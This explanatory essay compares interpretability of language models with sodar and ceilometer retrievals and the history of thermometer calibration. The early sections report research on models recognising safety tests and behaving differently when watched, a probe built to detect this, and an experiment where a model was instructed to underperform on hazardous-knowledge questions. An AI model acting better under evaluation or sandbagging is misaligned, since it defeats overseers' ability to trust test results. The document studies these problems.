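# Inferring hidden quantities from indirect signals: sodar, ceilometers and the reading of AI models' internal states

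## What does it mean to measure something that no instrument touches?

Remote sensing means inferring the properties of something distant from the sound, light or other radiation that reaches an instrument. Airports and weather services depend on it. A sodar (short for sonic detection and ranging) sends pulses of sound into the air and infers the wind from the faint echo, while a ceilometer uses laser light to find the height of clouds. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models, involves a similar task. Researchers often want to know things that a language model's text does not reveal, such as what the model believes or plans, and they try to infer them from the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

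A sodar on the ground can measure the wind 200 metres above a field. It emits a chirp, and the air scatters a little of the sound back. If the air is moving, the echo returns at a slightly different pitch. A computer works out the wind speed at that height from the echo's delay and pitch. According to *About Sodar*, an introduction by the manufacturer ART, such systems also measure turbulence in the lower atmosphere.

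A language model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the result less useful. Asking the model is not much help, because the question "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that sorts test prompts from ordinary ones using only the internal numbers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta. The detector outputs a score, but people want to know whether the model believes it is being tested.

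### The vocabulary, on a household thermometer

A thermometer with red alcohol in a glass tube illustrates every part of the problem. The temperature of the room is the hidden quantity, or *state*, and the height of the red column is the *signal*. A *forward model* is a rule for predicting the signal from the state. Alcohol expands as it warms, so at 20 degrees the column in this particular tube stands, say, eight centimetres above the bulb. *Inversion*, which atmospheric scientists also call *retrieval*, infers the state from the signal, in this case 20 degrees from eight centimetres. The scale printed on the thermometer has the inversion built in, so hardly anyone notices that step.

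*Calibration* means establishing how an instrument's output maps to the quantity it reports. To calibrate a thermometer, a maker might stand the tube in melting ice and mark 0, stand it in a bath that a better thermometer measures at 40 degrees and mark 40, then divide the gap evenly. Forecasters and machine-learning researchers use the word differently. They call a forecaster well calibrated if it rains on seven out of ten of the days given a "70% chance of rain". This report calls that *probability calibration*.

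*Validation* comes later, when the owner hangs the finished thermometer beside an independent one and compares them. The second reading serves as *ground truth*, although the second thermometer has errors of its own and may be hanging nearer the radiator. The *prior* is whatever one assumes about the state before looking at the signal. Someone who reads 45 degrees in a living room in January will suspect that sunlight is hitting the bulb. The weaker the signal, the more the estimate depends on the prior. *Latent Twins* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates cloud and surface conditions almost instantly from simulated satellite spectra. This estimate can then serve as the prior for a much slower inversion that uses the full physics.

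Even a thermometer, which touches the air, requires inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates an instrument's *indication* from a *measurement outcome*. The indication is a fact about the instrument, such as the column standing at 21, while the outcome is a claim about the room, preferably with an error attached. Getting from one to the other takes assumptions about the instrument and its surroundings, so two people can draw different outcomes from the same reading if one allows for the sunbeam and the other does not. Measuring from a distance adds more ways for the inference to go wrong.

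### What there is to read inside a language model

A language model begins by chopping text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens and then does some further arithmetic on it. The layer adds its result to the vector it received. If x(n) is a token's vector on entering layer n, then

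x(n+1) = x(n) + f(n),

where f(n) is whatever that layer computes from the token's vector and those of the tokens before it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A layer's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with every prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, so a 500-token prompt produces around 330 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

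Nguyen and colleagues reduce these to one. They collected activations from contrasting texts, some representing testing and others deployment, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The rescaled difference is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they multiply the activation at each token by this direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. They then average these sums over the tokens and compare the result with a threshold. This kind of detector is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a labelled property from activations. The direction and threshold correspond to the scale on a thermometer, and the labelled texts to the ice and warm bath used to calibrate it.

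The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chosen probe reached 0.816. Random directions reached 0.517, and a classifier that used only the length of the prompt reached 0.584, so the probe was picking up more than length. The 0.816 is probably a little too high, because the probe was selected from 80, one trained for each layer, for scoring best on the same prompts that produced that figure. Part of the calibration therefore took place on the validation set.

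### If every number is readable, what is hidden?

One objection to comparing these two cases is that the wind at 200 metres is out of reach, while all 330 million of those numbers sit in a computer's memory, and anyone with the weights can print them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it repeat perfectly, and researchers can change any number at will, yet researchers still don't understand it. They compare this to the position of a physicist who could see and move every atom and knew all the forces.

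Researchers can read every number in a neural network without knowing what the numbers mean. Developers design the training process, but the network's way of doing its task emerges during training. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), compares this to growing a tomato, which people can do successfully by watering and weeding with no idea how the plant works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Although researchers could read every number in the network at any time, they worked out only afterwards that it had learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves.

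Researchers also cannot simply label a network's parts, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and so do larger components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat the meaningful variables, which they call features, much as physicists treat subatomic particles, as entities that researchers must posit to explain what they see.

Sodar and interpretability therefore differ in what is unknown. Physicists know how sound travels through moving air, so even before anyone builds a sodar they can calculate the echo that a given wind would produce. The wind itself is what they need to find. Interpretability researchers can read a model's activations exactly, but they don't know the rule that links those activations to a belief or a plan. In one sense they have a perfect forward model, because the network itself turns any text into activations.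 They can even roughly invert it by searching for other texts that produce nearly the same activation, though somebody still has to decide what those texts have in common. Nobody can write down the activations that *a belief in being tested* ought to produce. A probe doesn't require this, because it learns from labelled examples to infer the belief directly from the activations.

A worse difficulty is that the belief may not be a well-defined quantity. Wind is easy to define as the average velocity of the air in some volume over some number of minutes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines its unspoken belief as an internal state that reflects recognition of an evaluation without causing the model to generate words acknowledging it. The clause about words at least suggests an experiment, but "recognition" is hard to define.

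Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether, and in what sense, human beliefs are real. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* borrows a range of views from Daniel Dennett. It runs from Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs correspond to physical things in the brain, through Dennett himself, who thought them real in the sense that ascribing them predicts behaviour, to Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to discard the idea of belief altogether. Goedecke also gives an example of how a reading can go wrong. If someone who knows no German looks at a German verb, a mind-reader fluent in German could find a consistent pattern in that person's brain activity for "German verb", though only the mind-reader has that concept. A sufficiently clever probe could likewise find a pattern for a concept that the language model lacks.

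The psychologist Denny Borsboom has proposed a strict standard that would rule such readings out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a test valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause the variations in the test's results. Goedecke similarly advises keeping probes simple and trusting a pattern only if turning it up or down changes what the model does.

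In a similar test, Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that implied real deployment restored 83% of the lost accuracy. Adding the probes' directions to the residual stream restored less than 5% at every strength they tried. The strengths may have been too small, or the added sentence may have worked through something other than the model's belief that it was deployed. Still, a direction can evidently separate test prompts from ordinary ones quite well without being what the model acts on.

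### Calibrating a thermometer with no true temperature to check against

Scientists faced a similar problem with temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang calls it the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that relies on a law. NYU's lecture notes on the book set it out in four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something observable, Y. This inference requires a law, X = f(Y). But nobody can test the form of f, because the test would need values of X as well as Y.

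This was a practical problem as well as a logical one. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed everywhere between the freezing and boiling points of water, even when makers had calibrated them at both. Where mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. The fixed points were also unreliable. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* how Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century Genevan, spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the air out of its water. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.

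De Luc also tried to find out which thermometer liquid gave the right temperature. He mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, reasoning that the true temperature should be exactly halfway between them, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7. But John Dalton pointed out in 1808 that this reasoning assumes water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, so De Luc's reference value depended on an assumption about temperature, the quantity he was trying to measure.

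In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by looking for a type of thermometer whose specimens at least agreed with one another. He called this property comparability, and it was a weaker requirement than accuracy. Mercury thermometers did not meet it. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made of different glass, read 354°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340°C. This agreement did not prove that air gave the true temperature, and if two kinds of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed with each other, the test could not have decided between them.

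Agreement between different methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods may share a bias. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much clay shrank in them, but his critics preferred other methods. According to Chang, as quoted in the NYU notes, each of those methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Chang's general answer is *epistemic iteration*, in which people start from standards they cannot fully justify, use them to build better ones, and then correct the original standards. On this view, the circularity is harmless as long as each round makes theory and instruments fit together better.

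### The thermometer as a model for interpretability

Writers on AI safety have used thermometers as an analogy for some time, mostly as a warning. They were criticizing a plan to automate interpretability by having people write explanations of parts of a network and then training another network to imitate the explanations. The equivalent in thermometry would be to have people stick their fingers into things and report how hot they feel, then train a network to imitate the reports. Unlike this device, a thermometer has a simple output that reliably predicts things across many situations. If it reads higher for one object than for another, the first will cool and the second will warm when they touch. On this argument, most of the work of inventing an instrument is finding such a regularity.

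Some replied that part of what people want to measure may exist only in someone's head, in which case human reports are the right instrument, as they would be for *perceived* heat. Others doubted that anyone can say what such reports measure. The dispute is less hypothetical now that some tools produce sentences, which are easier to read than scores but much harder to check. One such tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, translated the activations of the company's model Claude during a test as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had voiced no suspicion.

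A comment on *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, a post praising Chang, raises what may be the best objection to the whole analogy. Temperature is unusually easy to measure because objects in contact drift towards the same temperature, so almost any object can serve as a rough thermometer. The things people want to measure in neural networks differ in kind and have no such tendency to converge. The post's author replied that the real history was much less tidy, which is fair but does not fully answer the objection. The physics of boiling water has also stayed the same since 1776, whereas a probe fitted to one model may be of no use on its successor.

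Regnault's test survives this doubt, since it needs no theory of what is being measured. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, in effect revives it for instruments that learn their own scale from data. Two thermometers of this sort could both pass the usual tests of accuracy yet disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. Good probability calibration would not rule this out, because each could report its own error rate correctly and still differ systematically from the other. Žliobaitė proposes checking for *measurement stability* by retraining the instrument in ways that ought not to matter and seeing whether the readings still agree. For the evaluation-awareness probes, which came from six different training sets, that would mean comparing their outputs prompt by prompt, which is separate from measuring how often each one is right.

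No published work seems to compare interpretability with sodars, ceilometers or weather balloons. The closest is *Looking into the black box*, a conference abstract that instead applies tools developed for language models to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model. Any parallel with atmospheric instruments therefore has to be supported by argument. The comparison is worth trying because people who work with sodars, unlike Regnault or interpretability researchers, know the law that links state to signal and can send up a balloon when they doubt the answer.

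## How does a sodar turn echoes into wind speed?

A sodar's forward model is a few lines of trigonometry, which the instrument's software inverts to calculate wind speed from the echoes. Most of the difficulty is that the model holds only under certain conditions, which the air over a real field does not always meet.

### From the pulse to the echo

UAH's *Doppler Sodar* describes an instrument at the University of Alabama in Huntsville that emits a pulse of sound near 2,000 Hz about every six seconds. It alternates among three beams, one pointing straight up and two tilted 15 degrees from the vertical in directions at right angles to each other. Many sodars steer their beams without moving parts, using a grid of small loudspeakers. Each row sounds a fraction of a cycle after the row before, so the combined wave leaves at an angle. The same speakers then act as microphones to pick up the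 echoes.

Perfectly uniform air would return no echo, but real air contains small pockets that are slightly warmer or cooler than their surroundings. Sound travels through them at slightly different speeds, so each pocket scatters a little of the pulse. In *On the Theory of SODAR Measurement Techniques*, Antoniou, Jørgensen and colleagues (2003) explain that the echo comes mainly from temperature fluctuations about half a wavelength across. Reflections from structures of that size differ in their round trip by a whole wavelength, so they arrive in step and add up. At 2,000 Hz the wavelength is 17 centimetres, so the relevant pockets are about 8.5 centimetres across. The echo from 100 metres up has only around a hundred-trillionth of the power that a 4,500 Hz sodar sends out.

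A sodar calculates the height of an echo from its delay. The sound travels up and back, so an echo that returns after t seconds comes from a height of ct/2, where c is the speed of sound. At 340 metres per second, an echo from 200 metres takes about 1.2 seconds. The software cuts the returning sound into slices of time, called range gates, and treats each slice as coming from one layer of air. A pulse that lasts 50 milliseconds blurs the layers by about 8.5 metres. The speed of sound depends on temperature, but an error of 15 degrees in the assumed temperature shifts the 200-metre layer by only 5 metres.

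The pitch gives the speed. If the air is moving away along the beam, the sound reaches the receding pockets at a slightly lower frequency, and the return trip lowers it by about the same amount again. The size of this Doppler shift is

Δf = 2fv/c,

where f is the transmitted frequency and v is the speed of the air along the beam. In *Remote Sensing of Micrometeorological Quantities*, Coulter (2002) gives a sensitivity of 6 to 12 Hz per metre per second for sodars that work between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz.

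### A wind of 8 metres per second

Suppose one beam leans 15° from vertical and a horizontal wind of 8 m/s blows in the direction it leans, away from the sodar. The wind's speed along the beam is 8 × sin 15°, or about 2.07 m/s. With a pulse frequency f of 2,000 Hz and a speed of sound c of 340 m/s, the echo comes back about 24 Hz lower than the pulse. The sodar calculates the 2.07 m/s from this shift, then divides by sin 15° to get the wind speed of 8 m/s.

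The Doppler shift is just over 1% of the transmitted frequency, and the echo is spread over a range of frequencies. According to *SODAR calibration for wind energy applications* (Bradley, Antoniou and colleagues, 2005), a 50-millisecond pulse produces a peak in the frequency spectrum with a half-width of around 20 Hz, nearly as large as the shift. Because the signal also contains noise, sodars usually average over five to ten minutes before reporting a wind.

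One beam cannot separate horizontal from vertical motion, and the wind also has two horizontal components, so a sodar needs at least three beams. Call the horizontal components u and v, the vertical one w, and the tilt θ. If r1, r2 and r3 are the speeds along the two tilted beams and the vertical one, then

r1 = u sin θ + w cos θ

r2 = v sin θ + w cos θ

r3 = w.

The third equation gives w directly. Substituting it into the first gives u = (r1 − r3 cos θ) / sin θ, and v follows in the same way.

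Dividing by sin θ magnifies small errors, by a factor of nearly four at 15 degrees. Some systems assume that w is zero when the vertical beam returns a bad signal. If the air is rising at 0.3 m/s, too gently for most people to notice, the speed along the tilted beam is 2.36 m/s instead of 2.07, and the software reports a horizontal wind of 9.1 m/s when the true value is 8.

The tilt matters almost as much. If the beam leans 16 degrees but the software assumes 15, the reported wind speed is 6.5% too high. At an 18-degree tilt, each degree of error changes the reported speed by about 5%. Bradley and colleagues call errors this large unacceptable for wind energy, where the target is usually below 1%. The energy in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so an 8% error in speed becomes a 26% error in energy. Temperature also changes the tilt slightly, because the angle at which sound from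 the rows of speakers combines depends on the speed of sound. For an 18-degree beam, Bradley and colleagues estimate that this changes the measured wind speed by 1.5% for every 10 degrees Celsius.

A larger tilt would reduce all these errors, but it would also move the beams further apart. Bradley, Barlow and colleagues (2015) describe this trade-off in *A sodar for profiling in a spatially inhomogeneous urban environment*. By their formula, a random error of 0.1 m/s along each beam becomes about 0.54 m/s in a horizontal wind component at a tilt of 15 degrees, but only 0.26 m/s at 30 degrees. Commercial sodars use 15 to 20 degrees as a compromise, which works reasonably well over even ground but is doubtful over a city. The team tried to avoid the trade-off by using a single vertical pulse and eight clusters of microphones around the focus of a dish, which kept the sampled volumes closer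 together. The prototype worked in principle, but the expected advantages did not appear because the dish formed broader beams than the team had hoped and the pulse drifted downwind.

### What the trigonometry assumes

These equations give the wind speed only if two assumptions hold. One is that the pockets of air move with the wind, as Coulter notes. This matters because the Doppler shift measures the speed of whatever scattered the sound, which the software reports as wind speed.

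The other is that the same wind blows through all the beams. Antoniou and colleagues calculate that at an 18-degree tilt and a range of 200 metres, the centres of the sampled volumes lie up to 88 metres apart, while each beam is about 35 metres wide, so the volumes do not overlap. The three equations contain one u, one v and one w, but the measurements come from three different volumes of air at slightly different times. Over flat ground, the differences between the volumes are mostly random and shrink with averaging. The equations cannot be used to check whether the differences behave this way at a particular site, because three equations in three unknowns always have a solution.

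### No echo does not mean no wind

A sodar depends on differences in temperature, so it can fail in fast-moving air. Strong mixing can leave neighbouring pockets of the lower atmosphere at almost the same temperature, and turbulence then produces hardly any echo. In *Comparing Pulsed Doppler LIDAR with SODAR and Direct Measurements for Wind Assessment*, Kelley, Jonkman and colleagues (2007) report that their sodar on the high plains of Colorado often performed poorly late in the afternoon, when the air was well mixed, and also when relative humidity fell below 40%, because dry air absorbed more of the sound.

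When the echo is missing, the correct entry in the record is "no data". A zero would mean there was no wind, but a missing echo is mainly evidence about the air's temperature or humidity, or about the background noise.

Leaving the gaps blank does not fully solve the problem either, because the gaps are not random. If the wind blows at 6 m/s for seven equal periods and 12 m/s for three, the true average is 7.8 m/s. If the three windy periods return no echo, averaging only the available readings gives 6 m/s, and counting the gaps as zeros gives 4.2 m/s. Bradley and colleagues warn of this kind of bias, especially high up and in near-neutral air, where temperature neither drives nor suppresses mixing. They tried to use two standard measures of atmospheric stability to predict how often data would be missing, but neither gave a complete description.

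### Echoes from the wrong thing

A fixed object causes the opposite problem, a strong signal from the wrong source. Sound leaks sideways from the main beam, hits a mast or a tree and returns with no Doppler shift, which the software may read as still air. If the real wind is light, the spectral peaks from the wind and the object can merge, and the reported wind speed is then too low but not zero. *Calibration of SODARs for wind energy applications*, by von Hünerbein, Antoniou and colleagues, lists the possible effect of fixed echoes as anything from 0 to −100%. Deleting every reading with zero shift would also delete real calms. Operators can instead look for a horizontal line that stays at one height on a week-long display, turn the beams away from tall structures, or use software that recognises the different shape of a fixed echo.

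Noise can also be mistaken for wind. A program that picks the highest point in a spectrum will find one even if the spectrum contains only noise, so manufacturers add thresholds for signal strength and checks for consistency, though they mostly keep the details secret. Some false signals pass these checks because they are real echoes assigned to the wrong height. Antoniou and colleagues give the example of a three-beam sodar that is set to measure up to 150 metres but whose pulses return detectable echoes from 500 metres. When the first beam fires again after 2.65 seconds, echoes of its previous pulse are still arriving from 450 metres, and the software assigns them to air near the ground. Waiting longer between pulses prevents this.

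In *Wind profiling in the lower atmosphere from wind-induced perturbations to multirotor UAS*, González-Rocha, De Wekker and colleagues (2020) wanted to validate wind estimates from a small drone against two sodars in Virginia. They found that noise from a drone flying close by could corrupt the sodars' measurements.

Rain also scatters sound, and raindrops fall at several metres per second instead of moving with the wind, which breaks the first of the two assumptions. If the software does not detect this fall in the vertical beam, the same factor that turned 0.3 m/s into 1.1 m/s turns a fall speed of 6 m/s into a horizontal error of 22 m/s. Von Hünerbein and colleagues list errors of 20 to 30 m/s for rain in their error table. Bradley and colleagues tested whether one sodar's output could identify wet periods, using the strength of the vertical echo divided by its signal-to-noise ratio.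 The result was typically 20 to 50 in dry weather and could rise to about 100 in rain, but this was only a weak indication of rain, so they recommended installing a rain gauge. Rain echoes can also be useful. Coulter notes that small high-frequency sodars can often separate them from the echoes from air and estimate the sizes of the drops.

Hills break the assumption of uniform flow. Air speeds up over a crest, so a mast on the summit stands in the fastest wind while the tilted beams of a sodar beside it sample slower air over the slopes. In *A Review of Sodar Accuracy*, Bradley and Mikkelsen (2012) use a simple model of flow over a bell-shaped hill. If the steepest slope is 1 in 10 and the sodar measures as far above the crest as the hill is high, the model predicts a reading 5% too low. More averaging does not help, because the error always has the same sign, and neither does adding a second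 instrument with the same geometry. At Myres Hill in Scotland, a sodar and a lidar, which measures wind with laser light, had statistically indistinguishable errors relative to a mast, since both combined measurements from separate volumes as if the wind were the same in each.

### Sodars beside a mast

Engineers can check a sodar against an instrument that measures the wind by direct contact. Balloons are poorly suited to this because one rises through the lowest 200 metres in under a minute, while a sodar averages its measurements over ten minutes. Engineers therefore use masts, usually fitted with cup anemometers, whose cups spin in the wind.

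The most thorough of these trials was the Profiler Inter-comparison Experiment (PIE), which Bradley and colleagues describe in their 2005 report. In 2004, three commercial sodars stood for several months about 70 metres from a mast almost 120 metres high at Høvsøre, a flat site near the west coast of Denmark. They used different frequencies to avoid interfering with one another. After filtering out rain, fixed echoes and other bad data, the team fitted a straight line through the origin, sodar speed = m × cup speed, to thousands of ten-minute averages at each height. A perfect match would give m = 1.

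| Height | AeroVironment | Metek | Scintec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.082 | 0.944 | 1.013 |
| 60 m | 1.085 | 0.935 | 0.984 |
| 80 m | 1.083 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| 100 m | 1.079 | 0.923 | 0.961 |
| 120 m | 1.080 | 0.936 | 0.942 |

Near the top of the mast, the AeroVironment sodar read about 15% higher than the Scintec one in the same wind. The squared correlation between each sodar and the mast, which runs from 0 to 1, was still always at least 0.9. For the AeroVironment at 40 metres it was 0.983, even though the error was 8%. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, even if that line is not the one on which the sodar and mast speeds are equal. The dip in the Metek slope at 100 metres came partly from fixed echoes that the filter missed. Missing echoes also reduced the amount of usable data higher up. The AeroVironment and Scintec sodars each supplied 6,580 usable averages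 at 40 metres but only 4,676 at 120.

Calibration removed much of the error. Correcting the AeroVironment and Metek sodars with their own slopes at 40 metres brought both within about 2% of the mast at every height, so a short, cheap mast could largely replace a tall one. The method failed for the Scintec, whose slope changed with height. The team also tested a different AeroVironment sodar at a Dutch site. Its slope against a cup anemometer at 45 metres was again 1.08, and the correction predicted the wind at 70 metres to within 0.4%. On data from another season, however, the corrected readings were 1.8% too low, so Bradley and colleagues advise recalibrating at least once a season.

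After calibration, the sodar's ten-minute readings still scattered around the fitted line by about 0.4 m/s. Two cup anemometers on the mast, at 60 and 80 metres, scattered around their own fitted line by a similar amount, with no significant difference in winds up to 11 m/s. The report concludes that the sodar was at least as reliable as the cups. That seems too strong, because the cups were at different heights and the sodar was 70 metres away. Both comparisons therefore include real differences in the wind, and similar scatter does not show that the instruments' own errors were equal. The result does suggest that differences in the wind caused much of the scatter.

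### How good is a squared correlation of 0.98?

Bradley and Mikkelsen examine the squared correlation, which manufacturers and users often quote as a measure of quality, and conclude that it is not a property of the instrument. Roughly,

R² = 1 − (scatter / spread of wind speeds)².

A comparison can look better simply because the wind speed varied more. For a sodar whose readings scatter by 0.5 m/s, R² is 0.99 when wind speeds have a standard deviation of 5 m/s. In steadier weather, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the same errors give an R² of 0.94.

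By one estimate, a sodar in ordinary use differs from a cup anemometer by 5 to 6%, or about 0.5 m/s in a wind of 10 m/s. Manufacturers typically quote 0.1 m/s or less. Simulations of turbulent wind suggested that the difference arises mainly because the sodar's beams sample separate volumes of air, and less because of the distance to the anemometer's mast or the way cups average wind speed. An experiment with a five-beam sodar supports this. Readings from two opposite beams, lined up with the wind, agreed best at the height where the air had just enough time to drift from one beam to the other between pulses.

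Researchers can get much higher scores by keeping only data from periods of low turbulence, as some had done in tests of lidars. Bradley and Mikkelsen expected sodars to do well in such a test too, though nobody had tried it by 2012. But they pointed out that it might mean discarding whole days of data, and that the result would not show what a user at a wind farm should expect.

Mast measurements have errors too. Kelley and colleagues compared about 585 hours of sodar data with anemometers at four heights on a 120-metre lattice tower. The wind speeds differed by only 0.13 m/s on average, but the tower's anemometers generally read higher than the sodar below about 10 m/s and lower above it. They traced this change to the tower's steel tubes, whose drag falls sharply as the wind strengthens, altering the flow around the instruments even five tower-widths away. They concluded that anemometers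 on side arms cannot serve as the ultimate reference. Calibrating the sodar against the tower would have copied the tower's errors into the sodar. Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with a cup anemometer that always reads 5% low. An accurate sodar calibrated against it will also read 5% low at every site.

### Calibrating the beams without a mast

If the formula is known and the main doubt is about one number in it, another approach is to measure that number. The Doppler shift is easy to calculate, so Bradley and von Hünerbein (2013), in *Beam Geometry Calibration of SODARs Without Use of a Mast*, set out to measure the uncertain part, the beam's effective angle. A real beam is a cone several degrees wide, and its effective angle is the single angle that would give the same reading.

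In one experiment, a sodar was mounted on a frame and tipped back and forth by known amounts to find the true angle of its beam. Suppose the beam leans θ from the vertical and the frame adds a further Δ. In a steady horizontal wind of speed u, the speed along the beam changes from u sin θ to u sin(θ + Δ). Dividing the second by the first removes u, so the ratio depends only on θ and Δ. Since Δ can be read from a digital level, the ratio gives θ without anyone having to know the true wind speed. With an extra tilt of 15 degrees, the ratio is 1.93 if the beam leans 15 degrees and 1.87 if it leans 16.

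On very flat land in western Denmark, this gave an effective angle of 18.27 degrees, with an uncertainty of 0.23. The angle calculated from the speaker spacing and sound frequency was 18.32 degrees. Allowing for vertical motion gave 18.55 degrees, with an uncertainty of 0.54. An error of 0.2 degrees changes the wind speed by roughly 1%, so the simpler calculation, which ignored vertical motion, came close to the accuracy needed for wind energy.

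The result also casts some doubt on Bradley and colleagues' explanation for why the AeroVironment sodar read 8% high in the earlier trial. They suspected that, because the beam was wide, the more tilted side of the cone counted for more and raised the effective angle from 18.3 to about 19.6 degrees. The sodar on the frame had the same frequency and speaker spacing but showed no such increase. However, it was a different unit, and the one at Høvsøre had an enclosure that may have altered its beam, so the cause of the 8% error is still uncertain.

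The method needs no outside reference, but it still relies on several assumptions about the air. The sodar takes its upright and tilted readings in successive periods, so either the wind must stay similar between them or the operator must average over enough cycles for changes to cancel. Tilting the sodar also lowers the height that a given echo delay corresponds to. At a 40-degree tilt, an echo that would have come from 100 metres comes from about 80, so the wind must be much the same at both heights. Most importantly, the flow must be uniform across the beams, which is why Bradley and von Hünerbein restrict the method to flat, even terrain. If an operator calibrated a sodar there and then moved it to a hilltop, the beam angle would still be right, but the measured wind speed could be 5% too low.

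## How does a ceilometer turn reflected light into cloud height?

Like a sodar, a ceilometer measures distance by timing an echo, but its pulse is infrared light, which travels almost a million times faster than sound. Light travels 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so an echo that arrives 10 microseconds after the pulse was sent comes from a height of 1,500 metres.

Ceilometers can usually time returning light accurately enough. Vaisala, a Finnish manufacturer, gives its CL61 ceilometer an accuracy of ±5 metres against a hard target. *Operational performance of the Vaisala CL61 ceilometer for atmospheric profiling* (Le, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CL61 sends about 9,500 pulses a second, so light has time to return from almost 16 kilometres away before the next pulse leaves. Clouds are more difficult to locate than hard targets because light comes back from the haze below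 the cloud, from its ragged lower edge and from some way inside it. The software therefore needs a rule for which part of the return marks the cloud.

### The lidar equation

A ceilometer is a simple kind of lidar, the light-based counterpart of radar. Its forward model is the lidar equation, which gives the power P that the receiver records from height r:

P(r) = C · O(r) · β(r) · (1/r²) · exp(−2∫α dr′) + B,

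where the integral runs from the instrument up to r.

C is the instrument constant, which accounts for pulse energy, lens size and detector sensitivity. O(r) is the overlap, the share of the laser beam at height r that lies within the receiver's field of view. *A robust automated technique for operational calibration of ceilometers* (Hopkin, Illingworth and colleagues, 2019) compares two common models. Vaisala's older CL31 sends and receives through the same lens and reaches full overlap at about 70 metres. Lufft's CHM15k has its laser and receiver side by side and doesn't reach full overlap until about 1,000 metres. Below those heights, the software has to scale the signal up.

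The backscatter coefficient, β(r), describes how strongly the air at height r scatters light straight back, per metre of air and per steradian, the unit of solid angle. The scattered light spreads out on its way down, so the lens catches a quarter as much from twice the height, which gives the factor 1/r².

The exponential accounts for light lost along the way. The extinction coefficient, α, is the fraction of the light that each metre of air scatters or absorbs. Adding up α along the path gives the *optical depth*, which is multiplied by 2 because the light crosses the same air twice. At an optical depth of 1, 37% of the light gets through one way and 14% makes the round trip. B is the background from sunlight and the detector's own noise.

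The software subtracts B, multiplies by r² and divides by C and O(r). The result is the *attenuated backscatter*, β(r) · exp(−2∫α dr′), which is the profile a ceilometer reports.

### One number for two unknowns

A profile with 1,000 heights has 1,000 measurements but 2,000 unknowns, because both backscatter and extinction are unknown at each height. A weak return from 2 kilometres could mean that the air there is clean, or that haze lower down has removed much of the light. Speidel and Vogelmann therefore call the equation underdetermined in *Correct(ed) Klett–Fernald algorithm for elastic aerosol backscatter retrievals*. A sodar, by contrast, has three equations for three wind components, provided the same wind blows through all its beams.

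The usual remedy is to assume a value for the *lidar ratio*, S = α/β, measured in steradians. The extinction is then Sβ, which leaves only one unknown at each height. The ratio depends on the type of particle. Hopkin and colleagues use 18.8 for cloud droplets and give values close to 20 for sea-salt haze, and from 40 to 100 for dust, smoke and ash.

Suppose a layer of haze 500 metres deep has a backscatter of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per metre per steradian. The signal from the layer doesn't show whether it is sea salt or smoke, so its lidar ratio has to be assumed. With a ratio of 20, the extinction is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per metre and the optical depth is 0.1, so exp(−0.2), or 82%, of the light survives the round trip. With a ratio of 50, the optical depth is 0.25 and only 61% survives. For the same recorded return from the air above the haze, the second assumption therefore implies about 35% more backscatter there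 than the first (0.82/0.61 ≈ 1.35).

This example treats 1 × 10⁻⁵ as the true backscatter throughout the haze, but the lower part of the haze weakens the signal from the upper part before the instrument records it. If the *recorded* value is 1 × 10⁻⁵ throughout the layer, the surviving fraction is 1 minus 2S times the sum of the recorded backscatter, and that sum is 0.005 here. The surviving fraction is then 80% for a ratio of 20 and 50% for a ratio of 50, so the difference above the haze grows from 35% to 60%. A ratio of 100, which is within the range for smoke and dust, gives a surviving fraction of zero and makes the calculated backscatter above the layer infinite.

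### Klett's inversion

That infinity is a symptom of a general weakness in working upwards from the ground. Each step subtracts the light already lost, and small errors grow as the remainder shrinks. In 1981 James Klett made the calculation stable by starting at the far end of the profile and working down. If X(r) is the signal with the background removed and multiplied by r², and R is a chosen height near the top, the simplest version of his solution is

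α(r) = X(r) / [X(R)/α(R) + 2∫X dr′],

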